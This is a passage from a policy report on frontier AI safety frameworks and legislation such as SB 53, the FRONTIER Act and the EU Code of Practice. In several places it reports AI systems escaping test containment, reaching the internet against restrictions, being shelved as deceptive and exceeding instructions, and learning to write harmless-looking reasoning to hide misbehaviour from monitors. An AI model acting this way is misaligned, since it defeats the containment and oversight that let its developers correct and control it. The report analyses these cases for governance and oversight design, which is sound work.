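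OpenAI's older internal policy, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), also required models with "High" capability to have adequate safeguards before deployment. Only "Critical" models, those that could create unprecedented routes to severe harm, needed them sooner.

SB 1047 would have covered the test more clearly. It required developers to have a protocol, before training, for managing the risks of developing a model as well as operating it. But the bill's requirement to assess the model and add safeguards before use did not apply to reasonable evaluation. OpenAI would have been relying on a plan written before it knew how good the model was at hacking, unless it had updated the plan since.

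The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, might not cover a similar one. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of powerful AI systems. According to Broadband Breakfast, it covers systems that a company offers to third parties, and incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The OpenAI model was unreleased, and the breach started inside a test. By contrast, the SAFE AI draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see a model before release.

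It is harder to say whether a better plan would have prevented the breach. A plan that simply recorded OpenAI's mistaken belief that its test environment was isolated would have changed nothing, but one that required OpenAI to attack the environment before using it might have exposed the weakness. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now does this continuously, with teams of its strongest models trying to reach the live internet, cross security boundaries and contact agents they are meant to be isolated from.

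Testing of this kind has limits too. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was introducing tighter network restrictions and continuous security testing. In September another of its agents got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models.

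### Whether to require planning before training

The best argument for an early deadline is that a model's weights can be stolen as soon as the first copy is saved, long before release, and a plan written after the theft cannot get them back. Security also takes time to build. Help Net Security reported that when OpenAI raised the standards for its research environments after the breach, the work caused significant costs and delays, and many training and evaluation jobs stayed paused until engineers had moved them to more secure systems. If OpenAI had planned earlier, it would still have had to pay for that security, but it might have avoided some of the interruption.

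Developers can also do harm while training and testing a model. In August, OpenAI conceded in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as they become more capable.

Another reason to plan early is that some training decisions are hard to reverse. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends that developers avoid rewarding models for "reward hacks", which are risky or unintended ways of completing a task, and hide a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders that score its answers. If a grader can see the reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks harmless while it does something else, making the misbehavior harder for human or automated monitors to catch. A developer that considers these measures only at release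 may have to repeat the training.

One argument against early planning is that nobody knows what a model will be able to do before it exists, so a plan may prepare for a danger that never appears and miss one that does. The International AI Safety Report, quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, warned that early measures based on limited evidence "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary". It warned in the same passage that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared, or even make mitigation impossible if capabilities jumped suddenly.

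OpenAI's long-running model supports the opponents' case. The company found failures it had not seen before by letting staff use the model. It concluded that the experience reinforced the value of iterative deployment, which means releasing models gradually and learning from each step. That conclusion suits a company that wants to release models, but the evidence does show that no plan written before training would have listed those failures.

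The objection about guesswork applies much more to some parts of a plan than to others. A developer cannot choose the right filter for dangerous biology questions until it knows what the model can do. But it can decide in advance how to protect the weights, how to isolate the test environment, who watches the model's actions and who may stop a run. Most of OpenAI's changes after the breach were things it could decide in advance. For example, it aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If staff then cannot establish within 30 minutes that an apparent breach of a critical security boundary is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, a rule it could have written before training began.

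Some of the new controls did depend on capability. On 7 August OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, and then extended the monitoring rule to every use of the model with tools. A sensible law would therefore set more than one deadline. Plans for security, containment, monitoring and shutdown would be due before training, and test results and the safeguards that depend on them would be due before internal use. SB 1047 came close to this. The objection that developers would have to guess was much stronger against the bill's earlier draft, which asked them to judge a model's capabilities in advance.

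A law with a pre-training deadline would still have to define when training starts. Developers can now build several models from one base through further rounds of reinforcement learning. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it was too deceptive and went beyond its instructions, but the company hopes to do more reinforcement learning on the same base model. SB 1047's pre-training duties would have applied again only if fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A smaller run could change a model's behaviour considerably without requiring a new protocol, although the existing one would still apply.

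### Safety cases for training runs

OpenAI wrote in its reinforcement learning guidelines, published on 29 September 2026, that a developer's documentation for such training should ideally amount to a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk of an activity is acceptable. Under an ordinary if-then commitment, a developer acts once a test shows a dangerous capability. Under a safety case, the developer must instead show why it is safe to proceed, and must delay the training run if it cannot.

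OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new capabilities bring unexpected behaviour. According to The Indian Express, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or release.

OpenAI proposes that the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist should approve a run, according to *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* by the blogger thezvi. OpenAI also wants staff to record dissenting views, imagine in advance how a run might fail, and keep the ability to pause it or return to an earlier version. Thezvi would add the board and members of the technical staff as approvers, because OpenAI's three all come from the same level of management. He considers the proposals far better than current practice but doubts that they would amount to a safety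 case for a sufficiently advanced system.

By 18 November, OpenAI had reported introducing safety cases and requiring stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. It now divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. It trains frontier models without live internet access. During research, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it relies mainly on containment and monitoring. These reviews cover the stages that SB 53 regulates least, but OpenAI introduced them voluntarily, and SB 53 does not require other developers to do the same.

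A deadline could also depend on what a model can do. On 30 November OpenAI proposed that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass an agreed level of capability. The first level would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI suggested perplexity as one of the measures.

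A law could require a plan or a pause partway through a training run based on the model's perplexity, which the developer can measure during training. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text, and a lower figure is better. A model that gives each correct token a 25 per cent chance has a perplexity of 4, and raising that chance to 50 per cent lowers the perplexity to 2.

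Perplexity is not yet good enough for that purpose. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, says OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more dangerous without reaching the next level. OpenAI also calculated its published figures with its own internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

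The start of pre-training is easier to identify, and companies have shown that they can delay it. InfoCom reports that Anthropic put off pre-training of new advanced models by six weeks and described the decision as unrelated to any security incident. OpenAI cites its own September pause as a reason for common standards, because it stopped work without knowing whether its rivals were taking comparable precautions. A legal deadline before training would bind all developers, but OpenAI's proposal leaves open how the limits would be enforced and what role governments would have.

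## What the plan must contain

California's SB 53, which AGORA reproduces, lists ten topics that a large developer's safety framework must cover. The act requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic but sets no minimum standard for the answers, so a literal reading would allow a company to write one vague sentence on each.

Companies have a reason to write vague frameworks. A developer must comply with its own framework or risk a fine, so each precise promise adds to its legal risk. Its lawyers will therefore usually prefer "we may consider" to "we will".

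*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks that 12 companies had published voluntarily. Most of the real entries quoted here come from that study.

### The ten topics

The developer must first explain how it uses national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices, so readers can see whose methods the plan relies on. A company that writes only that it "takes account of best practice" doesn't identify those methods. Amazon's framework names the encryption standards that protect its models, so a security specialist can look them up and judge whether they are good enough. But few settled standards exist for testing dangerous capabilities, so even a careful company may have little to cite there.

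A risk threshold is the level of capability at which the company would treat a model as dangerous. Many companies wrote of "meaningful uplift" without saying how much uplift was meaningful. OpenAI was more precise about AI that speeds up AI research. Its threshold is reached when a generation of improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and that pace lasts for several months. A good entry also includes how often the company will test. Naver, a South Korean internet company, promised to test every three months or whenever performance had increased sixfold.

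In the entry on mitigations, the company should state what it will do once a model crosses a threshold and how well the safeguard has to work. A strong entry would commit the company to particular safeguards and set a measurable target, such as a requirement that attempts to get round a filter succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. Google DeepMind listed measures that it "may include", and no company in the study set a target of this kind.

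The developer must review its risk assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses one extensively inside the company. The plan should make clear who makes the decision, what evidence that person sees and which results rule out a release. Companies did relatively well on this, with 10 of the 12 describing a decision procedure in reasonable detail. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made this decision using one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. A weak entry would mention only that senior managers consider safety before a release.

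The entry on third parties should show whether anyone outside the company has tested its claims. SB 53 does not clearly require outside testing. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, promised to seek outside advice on its assessments only "as deemed appropriate". In a strong entry, the developer would state which models outsiders test, how much access they get and who controls their report. None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators write their findings without interference.

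The entry on updating covers what would make the company revise its framework and when a model has changed so much that it needs a new transparency report. It should list specific events, such as a serious incident or the discovery of a danger the company had not considered, because a promise to "review this document periodically" doesn't specify either. Microsoft promised to retest its models at least every six months to catch capability gains from fine-tuning and new tools.

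The developer must also describe how it protects unreleased model weights from theft or tampering, including by its own staff. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, wrote that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards" but gave no details. Google DeepMind tied its thresholds to security levels devised by the research organisation RAND, which rank protection by the kind of attacker it should stop. An outsider can then ask whether a company expects to stop a lone criminal or a foreign intelligence service.

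Incident response covers the first hours after something goes wrong. A strong entry specifies who is on duty, what that person may switch off and how often staff practise, instead of only saying that problems will be referred to "the relevant teams". NVIDIA, the chipmaker, committed to regular safety drills. Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law counts theft of the weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a company that wants to catch a theft before anyone gets hurt has to use a broader definition in its own plan.

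Internal governance is about who makes sure staff follow the plan. Google DeepMind's framework referred to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", so readers could not tell whom to hold responsible. G42 set up a board and listed its members by job title, including the general counsel and the head of technology risk. Anthropic let employees report breaches anonymously and promised a policy to protect them from retaliation.

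The last topic is catastrophic risk from internal use. OpenAI's entry, which applies only "in some cases", is weak. A strong entry would list the jobs the company gives its models, the systems the models can reach while doing those jobs, who monitors their actions, and what that person does if a model tries to avoid the monitoring.

### A plan for cyberattacks, step by step

Suppose that Larkfield, an invented company, has finished training a model and now applies the cyberattack part of its framework.

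The framework starts with a threat scenario. A criminal group with ordinary computer skills uses the model to break into a power company's network and demand a ransom, causing a blackout that costs more than $1 billion. The group cannot do this today because it has no experts. The developer therefore measures whether the model can carry out a whole intrusion without skilled help.

SB 53 requires Larkfield to cover this scenario only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A skilled hacker who supervised the attack and used the model as an assistant could do just as much damage, but the attack would fall outside California's definition of catastrophic risk unless the model also evaded control. The definition covers expert help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not with cyberattacks. Larkfield decides to plan for both cases.

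The developer sets the threshold at a 20 per cent success rate against well-defended networks. Its engineers build ten sealed copies of such networks and let the model attack each one 20 times. They switch off the model's refusals and give it good tools, because a criminal who had stolen the model could do the same. A separate team has already tried to break out of the test environment, because OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face began in a test of this kind.

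Larkfield also needs a safety margin. Tools that appeared after release roughly doubled the success rate of its earlier models, so the company acts at 10 per cent instead of 20. To allow for chance variation in the test results, it also requires the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval to be below 10 per cent.

The model succeeds in 18 of its 200 attempts, which is 9 per cent. The interval is:

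0.09 ± 1.96 × √(0.09 × 0.91 ÷ 200) = 0.09 ± 0.04

The true rate could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 13 per cent. Although 9 is less than 10, Larkfield cannot rule out that the model is over the limit, and the plan requires safeguards. (The real uncertainty is larger still, because 20 attacks on the same network are not fully independent.)

The plan specifies three safeguards: filters that block help with intrusions, monitoring that closes an account after repeated attempts, and wider access for security professionals whose identity Larkfield has checked. The filters must let through fewer than 1 per cent of outside testers' attempts. If all *n* attempts fail, the upper limit on the true success rate is about 3 ÷ *n*, so Larkfield needs 300 straight failures to support its claim. In the first round, the testers succeed four times. The engineers repair the filters, the testers devise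 300 new attempts, and none of them works.

If the limit is a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt, a person who makes 100 independent attempts has up to a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The developer therefore has to monitor for repeated attempts and close the account long before the hundredth.

The framework gives the release decision to the chief risk officer, who does not report to the head of product. She delays the release after the first round of filter tests, approves it with the filters on after the second, and signs a record of the results and her reasons. To overrule her, the chief executive must explain why to the board in writing.

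A competitor could write one sentence instead of all this: "We will assess whether our models give meaningful uplift to cyber attackers and apply appropriate safeguards before release." If its model also scored 9 per cent, it could release the model with or without filters, and nobody outside the company could show that it had broken its plan.

Larkfield's plan is much easier to check, but its numbers are still judgements, and nothing in it proves that 20 per cent is the right threshold. Real companies have the same problem. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the 12 had shown in advance that its thresholds and safeguards would keep the remaining risk below a stated limit.

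### The EU Code's process

CSIS sees signs of an emerging consensus that frontier developers should write and publish safety frameworks. There is less agreement on what the frameworks should contain. California gives developers a list of subjects to cover, while the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice gives them a procedure to follow.

A company that signs the Code must first identify the systemic risks its model might pose. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others, and write scenarios showing how the harm could happen.

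The company then analyses each risk. It gathers information such as research and data on past incidents, and it tests the model. It then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, compares the results with criteria it set in advance, including a safety margin, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the company adds safeguards and assesses the model again, and it cannot release the model until the risk is acceptable. It reports its reasoning and results to the European AI Office, the regulator, in a document about that model.

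SB 53 contains parts of this sequence. A Californian developer must describe how it bases its safeguards on its assessments, and how it reviews both before a release. But SB 53 does not specify what must happen if the review goes badly, or require a search for unlisted dangers. To satisfy the Code, Larkfield would have to expand its plan to estimate the probability and severity of an attack as well as the model's success rate, and to consider manipulation, which SB 53 does not mention.

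The EU's version is the better design because a company must explain how each part of the plan leads to the next. Its weakness is that it requires risk estimates. Nobody can reliably calculate the chance that a new model will contribute to a billion-dollar cyberattack, and a company can satisfy an official with a precise figure based on guesswork. An honest range with stated assumptions would be more useful.

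### The FRONTIER Act's nine topics

The text that the U.S. House of Representatives received in July follows California's list closely but covers nine topics instead of ten. It splits thresholds into two entries, one for setting them and one for testing models against them. It has no separate entry for applying mitigations or for managing the risk from internal use.

Leaving out mitigations probably matters little, because the bill defines a framework as a set of protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risk. The developer must also describe how it reviews its mitigations before releasing a model.

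The gap on internal use is more serious, because SB 53's entry on internal use is the only one that mentions models circumventing oversight. The bill partly makes up for this by requiring a developer to describe its review before any internal use of a model, whereas California requires this only for extensive use. The bill would therefore cover limited trials such as OpenAI's with its long-running model. The developer would still not have to explain how it manages the model once staff are using it.

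The bill also covers more cyber risk, because its definition of catastrophic risk includes help with a "cyber weapon" that is not publicly available. Larkfield would therefore have to consider the hacker who uses its model as an assistant.

| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act as introduced | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber risk in scope | Attacks by a model without meaningful human oversight | The same, plus help with cyber weapons that is not publicly available | Cyber offence in general |
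| Search for unlisted risks | Not among the topics | Not among the topics | Part of the process |
| Review before internal use | Only before extensive use | Before any use | Assessment continues throughout the model's life |
| If the developer finds the risk unacceptable | Depends on its own framework | Depends on its own framework and any federal minimum | No release until the risk is acceptable |
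| Minimum content | Ten topics, with no standard for the answers | Nine topics, plus federal regulations | Detailed measures under each step |

The bill's biggest addition is a power to set minimum requirements for what frameworks must contain. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to issue regulations covering every topic on the list within 180 days of enactment, and review them at least once a year. Existing large developers would have to publish their frameworks within a year of enactment, which would leave them about six months to meet the new rules.

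An official could then reject the competitor's one-sentence cyber plan. For example, the regulations could require every threshold to include a number, or every release decision to have a named owner. Much would depend on the official, because the bill does not say how demanding the minimum should be. The bill may also change before Congress votes on it. On 26 November, Broadband Breakfast reported that Representative Trahan had released a section-by-section outline of her revision, but no new bill text.

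### Limits on the pace of improvement

Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI draft and the MONITOR Act the strongest and most comprehensive bills so far. The SAFE AI draft appears to go beyond the lists in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act by letting the government require developers to specify and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, and to maintain set levels of human oversight.

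A limit on pace restricts how much a developer's models can improve between full safety assessments, which a risk threshold does not. Larkfield's threshold requires it to add safeguards when a model reaches a certain level of hacking ability, but a model might pass that level by a wide margin between two tests. Larkfield could promise that the success rate would rise by no more than 10 percentage points between full assessments. Its current model scores 9 per cent. If a quick check halfway through training the next one showed 19 per cent, Larkfield would have to pause training until it had carried out a full assessment. The pause would give it time to build safeguards suited to the new model's abilities.

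Companies have already tried to measure the pace of AI progress, though as a warning sign rather than a limit. OpenAI did so in its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Google DeepMind once used a model that could double the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of its own threshold, but later replaced the figure with "substantially accelerating from historical rates". A regulator could enforce a limit much more easily with the old wording.

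A developer finds out how much a model has improved only after the improvement has happened. If Larkfield checked its model once a month, it could discover that it had broken its promise three weeks earlier. More frequent checks would reduce the overshoot but cost more. A developer could also choose a test on which its models already score close to 100 per cent, so that further progress would hardly show.

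Human oversight is easy to promise but hard to measure well. A developer could promise that a person will approve every change an AI system makes to its own training code, or a fixed share of all its actions. But an employee who had to approve 1,000 actions in an eight-hour day would have less than 30 seconds for each, so the developer could meet its target without anyone checking the actions properly. A useful commitment would also cover how much time reviewers have and how often they catch errors planted to test them.

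### Grades for existing plans

The most detailed evidence in this report on the quality of company-written plans is a study that Stelling and colleagues did at SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' risk management. They took 65 criteria from a risk-management scheme that draws on industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process.

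The team scored each company on each criterion, from 0 per cent if its framework did not mention the subject to 100 per cent if the treatment was exemplary. A company that wrote "we may" scored lower than one that wrote "we will". One researcher first scored three of the areas and another scored governance, then two more reviewed all the scores. The team published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can check them.

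| Area | Lowest score | Median | Highest score | Best entries combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 7% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 5% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Treating risks | 5% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 7% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 8% (Cohere) | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The last column shows what a company would score if it copied the best of the 12 companies' entries on each criterion. That score is 54 per cent, three times the median. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a smaller company rather than to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI or Meta. As a reason for caution, the researchers suggest that a company with less capable models can promise more because it is less likely to have to keep the promise.

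Governance had the widest gap between the median entry and the best entries combined. Boards, risk officers and internal auditors are familiar from banking and nuclear power, so the researchers think most AI companies simply have not adopted them. Even the best entries combined did least well on risk analysis, perhaps because good methods do not exist yet. A regulator writing minimum requirements could therefore reasonably demand a named risk officer and an internal audit now, but would have to wait longer for numerical risk estimates.

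Nine of the 12 companies scored zero on looking for unknown risks, and the other three scored no more than 10 per cent. SB 53 would not have corrected this, because its ten topics do not include a search for unknown risks. The median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6 per cent, and companies mostly described research they hoped to do. All 12 scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept. Seven had nothing on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive risk officer was zero.

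Two companies made parts of their frameworks vaguer while the researchers were working. Google DeepMind removed the names of three internal councils and its figure for faster AI research. xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments, and its final framework, released in August 2025, dropped capability thresholds that were in the draft. Grok 4, released a month earlier, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests.

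These scores measure the quality of companies' written plans, not how safe the companies are, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card (a published description of a model and its test results). The criteria also give a company credit for having a threshold, whether or not it is set at the right level, so a plan with a precise but reckless limit could outscore a cautious plan with vaguer wording.

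The marking also involves judgement. SaferAI's researchers scored Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, by 21 per cent to 20, while AI Lab Watch, which grades more than the frameworks, gave Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20. The researchers disclosed that SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, which came third with 24 per cent, and this is a reason to treat that result with care. They also deliberately set a high standard, based on industries with decades of experience, so low scores were likely. The comparisons between companies and between subjects are more informative than the absolute figures.

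The study is better as a baseline than as a test of SB 53. The researchers assessed Anthropic's policy of May 2025, not the February 2026 version that dropped the company's promise to pause unilaterally, and the scores predate OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet California's requirements, but the researchers graded the voluntary policy because they considered it more comprehensive.

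## Who decides how much risk is acceptable

A legislature can require a developer to write a plan without deciding how safe the model must be. Larkfield, the invented developer, set its threshold for cyberattacks at a 20 per cent success rate against well-defended networks. If it had chosen 80 per cent, its plan would have been just as precise, and California could not have rejected it under SB 53.

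Lawmakers disagree about who should choose between 20 and 80. Under the lightest laws the developer chooses alone, and under the strictest proposals a government agency does. The table lists the standards roughly from least to most demanding.

| Law or proposal | Standard | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53; New York RAISE Act as amended | Developer describes its own thresholds and follows its framework | Developer |
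| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developer takes reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Developer, then a court |
| New York RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | No release at an unreasonable risk of critical harm (SB 1047 had a similar ban) | Developer, then a court |
| EU Code of Practice | Developer justifies its criteria and does not release a model that fails them | Developer, with the AI Office reviewing its reasons |
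| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | A licensed private assessor, for very large developers only |
| SAFE AI draft; Americans for Responsible Innovation's blueprint | Developer meets safety standards set by government | Government |

### Reasonable care and unreasonable risk

Under SB 53, a company that set its threshold for adding safeguards at an 80 per cent attack success rate could release a model that succeeded in 79 per cent of its attacks with no added safeguards. The act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the company could not tell the public that the model was harmless, but it could set a reckless threshold and still comply if it was honest about it.

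SB 1047's "reasonable care" comes from the law of negligence, in which a court compares what the defendant did with what a careful person would have done. American judges often explain the comparison with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, in a case about a barge that had broken loose:

B < P × L

A defendant who skipped a precaution was careless if its cost, B, is smaller than P × L, where P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a filter costs $50 million and lowers the chance of a $10 billion cyberattack by one percentage point. It prevents an expected loss of $100 million, so a careful developer would install it.

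Under this rule, developers have to do more as safeguards get cheaper or models get more dangerous, without the legislature having to amend anything. An industry also cannot lower the standard by being lax together. In 1932 Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for sailing without working radios, although most of their competitors had none either. But a developer finds out exactly what reasonable care means only when a court rules, usually after the harm.

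A developer can take every sensible precaution and still have a dangerous model. If Larkfield installed the best filters available and testers still got past them a tenth of the time, it would probably have taken reasonable care, but the remaining risk might be too high to release the model. SB 1047 therefore also barred developers from using or releasing a model while an unreasonable risk remained.

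New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025. It barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The 2026 amendments dropped the ban. A developer in New York must now describe how it decides whether to release a model, but it chooses how much risk would stop a release.

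The bill did not define "unreasonable", and competent engineers could disagree about any close case, which was a weakness of the ban. The ban would have mattered most in extreme cases, such as a developer releasing a model that it expected to help someone start a pandemic. The state could then have sued over the release itself. Under the amended act, it has to show that the developer broke its own framework or one of the reporting rules.

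### Criteria that the developer must justify

The EU's Code of Practice also lets a developer choose how much risk to accept, but the developer must justify its choice to the AI Office.

Larkfield would have to explain why it chose 20 per cent. It might argue, with supporting data, that skilled human attackers already succeed about that often against power companies. A figure of 80 per cent would be much harder to defend. The AI Office could question the data or the reasoning, whereas SB 53 does not require a company to give reasons.

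The Code's weakness is that it sets no level of risk that would settle a dispute between a developer and the AI Office. The developer writes the justification, and the office must find any flaws in it. That can work if the office's staff understand the model nearly as well as the developer does, but a small or inexperienced office will tend to accept any well-written justification.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophic risk

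The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, is more specific about what "acceptable" means. A very large developer's safeguards are adequate if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. An independent verification organisation would judge whether the safeguards meet this standard.

Suppose a new model is expected to bring benefits worth $20 billion, and the catastrophe its developer fears would cost $10 trillion. (At $10 million a life, which is within the range that US agencies use in such calculations, that is equivalent to a million deaths.) The model breaks even when:

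P × $10 trillion = $20 billion

P = 0.002, or 1 in 500

If the probability of the catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, the expected harm is $1 billion and the model passes easily. If it is 1 in 300, the expected harm is about $33 billion and the model fails.

The verdict therefore depends on a probability that nobody can yet measure well. An assessor might estimate the chance that a capable group will try to misuse the model, the chance that the group will get past the safeguards, and the chance that its attack will then succeed. If she puts each at 10 per cent, the combined probability is 1 in 1,000 and the model passes. A colleague who studies the same evidence and puts each at 15 per cent gets about 1 in 300, so the model fails. Testing the filters could narrow their disagreement about the second estimate, but the other two depend on the intentions and skill of people whom nobody has identified.

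Past releases don't help much either. If developers had released 50 frontier models without a catastrophe, the rule of thumb that Larkfield used for its filters (3 ÷ *n*) would put the upper limit on the risk of the next release at 6 per cent, which is 30 times the break-even figure of 1 in 500. Bringing the limit down to that figure would take 1,500 releases without a catastrophe, and the early ones would be poor evidence about a much more capable model.

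The values of the harm and the benefit are uncertain too. If the assessor thinks the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, the break-even probability falls to 1 in 5,000. If she keeps the original figure for harm but expects benefits of $200 billion, it rises to 1 in 50. A model that valuable could pass with a 1 per cent chance of killing a million people. Many people would reject that trade-off, especially since the developer and its customers would get much of the benefit while everyone else shared the risk.

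The bill's definitions also favour release. The assessor weighs all of a model's anticipated benefits, a term the bill does not define, against only its catastrophic risk. If criminals used the model for thousands of separate frauds, none costing close to $1 billion, the assessor would not count the losses.

Read literally, the test could let a developer skip a cheap safeguard. Suppose a $50 million filter would halve the risk from the model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. The filter would prevent an expected loss of $500 million, so a developer taking reasonable care would have to install it. But the model passes the benefit test without the filter, because its $20 billion in benefits far exceeds the $1 billion expected loss. In this case the FRONTIER Act would be less demanding than SB 1047. Congress could fix this by requiring both that the benefits outweigh the risk and that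 the developer adopt any further safeguard that costs little compared with the harm it prevents.

The test does improve on a ban on unreasonable risk in one way, by making the assessor consider what society loses if a useful model stays off the market. A model that speeds up the search for new drugs might save many lives, and a regulator who looked only at the danger could delay it without good enough reason.

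A failed assessment might not stop a release. Daniel King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill and says that under it the Commerce Department would intervene only when a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Fathom, which also supports the bill, praised it for setting "one public standard" but asked Congress to give the government more ways to make companies close gaps early.

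The benefit test could still change before any vote. It goes back at least to June, when the discussion draft defined "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, list three changes in Trahan's revision, none of which concerns the test: the bill would override only weaker state laws, expand incident reporting, and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help to build new models. Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), so the July definition was still the latest in a published bill.

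### Minimum content is not minimum safety

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary of Commerce would write minimum requirements for what a safety framework must contain. These requirements would not set how safe a model must be, though they could look like a government safety standard.

A content rule might require developers to express every threshold as a number. Larkfield's plan would satisfy that rule whether the company chose 20 per cent or 80. A safety rule would forbid the release of any model that succeeded in more than, say, 10 per cent of attacks unless the developer had added safeguards that met a set standard.

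Content rules are still useful because they would let outsiders compare companies' thresholds. A company that published 80 per cent when its rivals published 20 would have to defend the difference to journalists, customers and investors. But a company willing to put up with the criticism could keep its threshold.

An Under Secretary might also try to use the rulemaking power to set a level of safety. The regulations must address risk thresholds, so the official could argue that a minimum requirement for a threshold includes a limit on how high it may be. The developer would reply that the bill refers to thresholds "utilized by such developer", which implies that the developer chooses them. A judge would decide the question independently, because the Supreme Court ended deference to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes in 2024. If Congress wants the Under Secretary to have the power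 to limit thresholds, it should write that into the bill.

The distinction matters most for companies in the bill's middle tier, such as one that has spent $5 billion on AI in three years. Such a large developer would have to meet the content rules and hire an auditor to check that it followed its own plan but, as King explains, nobody would closely evaluate whether the plan was any good. The middle tier would therefore operate under something close to California's standard, though with better documentation.

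### Standards set by government

Federal officials have already made some of these decisions without a published standard. According to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), in June 2026 the Trump administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's most capable models, the Mythos class, and asked OpenAI to withhold GPT-5.6 temporarily. ARI, an advocacy group that wants government to set the safety standards, called the result a de facto licensing scheme. If the criteria were as unclear as ARI claims, a developer could not have known in advance what it had to do to win approval.

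ARI also claimed that no existing law or proposal required a developer's safety practices to be adequate. This is true of the three state laws, but the FRONTIER Act does set an adequacy test for the largest developers, though it may be hard to apply.

In August ARI published its own plan. Under ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a federal regulator would set binding minimum standards for every covered developer's framework and revise them on a fixed cycle. The standards would cover five areas:

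- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- offensive cyber capability
- AI that automates AI research
- harmful manipulation
- autonomy, including loss of control

Developers would still write their own frameworks and advise on the standards, since ARI accepts that they have the deepest technical knowledge. In each framework, the developer would have to explain why its tests were good enough and name the conditions under which it would stop. The regulator would also draw on government analysis, independent research and inspection results. If one company showed that a stronger safeguard was practical, the regulator could make it compulsory for all developers in the next cycle. The scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

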